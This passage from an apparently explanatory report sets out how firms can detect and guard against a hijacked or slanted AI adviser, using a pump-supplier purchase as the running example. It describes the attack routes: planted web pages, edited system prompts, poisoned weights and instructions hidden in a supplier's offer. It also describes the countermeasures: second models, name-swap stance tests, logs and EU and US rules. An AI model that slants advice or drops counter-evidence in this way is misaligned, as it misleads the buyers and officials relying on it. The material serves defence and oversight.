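A second opinion acts on the last link by giving the manager something to compare the advice with. How much it helps depends on whether the attacker can predict it. Liu and Sinchaisri, who modelled an adviser competing with the user's personal AI, derived how far such an adviser misses its target when it chooses the best possible recommendation. The average squared miss is

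$$L = g^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)\,t^2}{1 + (1-p)\,t\,(2+t)}$$

Here p is the chance that the user consults the personal AI, t is the weight she gives it relative to everything else, and g is the gap between the adviser's target and the personal AI's answer. The miss is zero when p is 0 and also when p is 1. If everyone always consults the personal AI and the attacker knows what it will answer, the attacker can exaggerate by exactly the right amount.

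Requiring a second model therefore gives a firm no protection through averaging the two answers, at least in theory, but it does make the attacker exaggerate more. Suppose that the manager and the second model both put A's reliability at 100, and the attacker wants to lower her estimate to 90. With the weights people gave each source in Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, the hijacked assistant has to report about 73. The gap between 73 and 100 is large enough to give the manager a reason to check the suppliers' documents. The second model is most useful as a warning of this kind, which is lost if she simply averages the answers. Changing the second source without notice would also help, because in the same theoretical model the hijacked assistant misses its target by more when it can't predict part of the second answer.

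The alarm fails if both models read the same poisoned source. If a planted page moves both assistants to about 85, their answers agree and the manager again ends up near 90. A model from a different company helps only against a changed system prompt or altered weights.

Telling the second model to be sceptical only partly makes up for its sharing sources with the first. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), material that models happened to read shifted their decisions. An instruction to be critical reduced the shift by about 37%, and a reminder to stay objective reduced the gap between models shown opposing opinions by only 15% to 20%. It is better to give the second model the two original offers and switch off its web search and document store. This removes planted pages, but it also removes honest reviews, and B could still have hidden an instruction in its offer.

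A person with separate knowledge, such as an engineer at another firm that runs B's pumps, is harder for an attacker to predict or reach. Consulting them takes an hour of somebody's time instead of costing a few pence, and a colleague who has already asked the same assistant adds very little.

### Separating the asker from the approver

Many firms already require a second signature on large purchases. The cockpit experiments give little reason to trust this by itself, since two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. But those crews shared one set of displays and one computer, whereas a firm can separate what the two people see. The manager could consult the assistant, while the approver gets the original offers, the criteria and the manager's recorded first judgement, and reads the assistant's analysis only after reaching a provisional view. Nobody has tested this arrangement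 against a slanted adviser. Its main drawback is that the approver must repeat part of the comparison.

The firm should also set the criteria before anyone consults the assistant. If the tender gives price 60% of the marks and repair time 40%, the assistant can't quietly reverse those weights, though it can still misreport a repair time or leave one out.

Omissions are the harder problem. *CogSLLaM* (Mator, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that splits the source documents and the model's summary into claims, maps which claims support or attack others, and flags a summary that has dropped important counter-evidence. This would act on the third link, where the slant enters the advice, and would suit the 60-page offer that the manager doesn't want to read. The paper describes a design and reports no trial with users. The program would also need to read the documents independently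 of the adviser, since a hijacked model could drop the same claim from both the summary and the map.

Logs let a firm identify which decisions to reopen, though they don't prevent wrong decisions. A useful log holds the question, the full answer, the model version, the system prompt in use at the time and the passages that the system retrieved. Without the last three, an investigator who finds a slant can't tell whether it came from an update, an edited instruction or a planted page. Logs cost little to store, but they contain trade secrets and personal data, and officials may avoid putting frank questions to a system whose records the public can request.

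An organisation can also give people the feedback that a single buyer never gets. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* learned from feedback how far to trust a model, although they showed no tendency to believe its true claims more than its false ones. A firm that records how its pumps perform and what the assistant predicted could pass both on to every later buyer. For purchases that last ten years, this feedback would arrive very late.

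### Testing an assistant's stance

A buyer can also look for the slant directly by asking the assistant the same kind of question many times. This checks the second and third links, before anyone relies on the advice. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers from each version, where p₁ and p₂ are B's shares of the recommendations before and after the change. For a rise from 50% to 60%, that is 384 per version, or about 770 in all.

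Another test takes less work and needs no older version of the assistant. The tester asks the assistant to recommend one of two suppliers' offers, then swaps the suppliers' names and asks again. An assistant that judges only the terms will recommend supplier B in half of the answers, because B has each offer half of the time. The tester then only has to check whether B's share of the recommendations differs from 50%.

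| B's share of recommendations when slanted | Answers needed to compare two versions | Answers needed for the name swap |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3,100 | 780 |
| 60% | 770 | 190 |
| 70% | 180 | 50 |

The name-swap test can raise a false alarm if B deserves its reputation. A model may favour B because it learned from honest reviews that B's pumps last longer. Running the same test on another developer's model, or on the previous version, helps to distinguish a preference based on reputation from one caused by a recent change.

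A buyer who doesn't know which topic to test needs many more answers. A firm that tests 200 kinds of purchase at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms from an honest assistant. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm near 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of answers needed to detect a 60% share from 190 to about 500 per topic, or 100,000 in total. At an assumed penny per answer, that is £1,000 a run, which a large company could afford after every update. Choosing the right 200 topics and phrasings is harder. Questions drawn from the firm's own logs would help. Testing through the same account, system prompt and document store that staff use would also help, because a clean copy of the model would pass even if the staff's version had been manipulated.

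Developers' published tests show the uses and limits of this method. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair making the same request from opposing political sides. Another model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, acknowledged opposing views or refused the request. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. Both companies chose their own topics and graded their own products, though Anthropic published its test so that others could run it.

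These tests would almost completely miss a narrow slant. If each of the 150 topics counted equally and a model became wholly one-sided on one of them, its average would fall by at most two thirds of a percentage point. Neither test covers pumps. Both also examine the model as the developer ships it, so they cannot detect what a software vendor added afterwards. A good score is therefore evidence against a broad political lean, but a buyer should still run tests on the decisions that matter to it.

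### What the law requires

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act bear on a slanted adviser, but they apply only to high-risk systems, which excludes most business advice. Article 14 addresses the person's decision by requiring that people who oversee a system can stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 addresses the attacker's access and the adviser's changed stance. It requires systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their output, including by poisoning training data or ready-made components, and requires measures to detect and respond to such attacks.

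Neither is binding yet, because an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The listed uses include hiring and managing workers, deciding on public benefits, some policing and migration decisions, and helping courts to interpret facts and law. The category will cover an assistant that a manager uses to rank job applicants or an official uses to assess a benefit claim. It won't cover one that a manager uses to compare pump suppliers, or a chatbot that a minister asks whether to build a dam, although the dam could affect more people than any one hiring decision. A firm that adapts a general chatbot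 for a listed use can take on the legal duties of its provider.

Even where Article 14 applies, awareness offers only weak protection. The labelling experiments show that people can become more sceptical of an adviser and still be influenced by it about as much. The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

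Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, is broader because it bans certain practices whatever the system's purpose. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The requirement of a changed decision is close to the definition of a successful hijacking.

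An operator who secretly slants a financial adviser towards ruinous products could well fall under the ban. The pump case probably wouldn't, since a firm that buys the slightly worse of two good pumps hasn't suffered significant harm. It would also be hard to prove that the manipulation changed the decision. The ban covers those who provide or use an AI system, so it fits an operator or an insider much better than a supplier who only publishes misleading pages. Advertising and fraud law may cover that supplier instead.

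The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for the most capable models, was published by the Commission in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Advice to a minister fits that description better than anything in the high-risk list. But signatories assess how their own models could be misused, and a vendor that slants a copy of such a model for its customers has not signed the code.

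American federal rules come closest to regulating stance. Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". This exception sensibly distinguishes advisers that declare their position from those that hide it. In December 2025, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the requirements into their contracts and to ask vendors for documentation.

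The order covers an official who uses a model that her agency bought, but not a private firm or an official who asks a chatbot on her own phone. Its neutrality principle is about ideology, so a model that favours one pump maker would break the order only if it breached the truthfulness requirement. The principle also covers only what developers do on purpose, which leaves out a model that someone else has poisoned. The only ideology the order names as an example of what to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion, so vendors have a reason to lean away from whatever the current administration dislikes. A neutrality test that the buyer controls could itself become a way to change a model's stance.

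A private buyer has to protect itself by contract. It can require the vendor to disclose commissions, announce every change to the system prompt or the model, keep the logs and allow tests of the adviser's stance through ordinary staff accounts.
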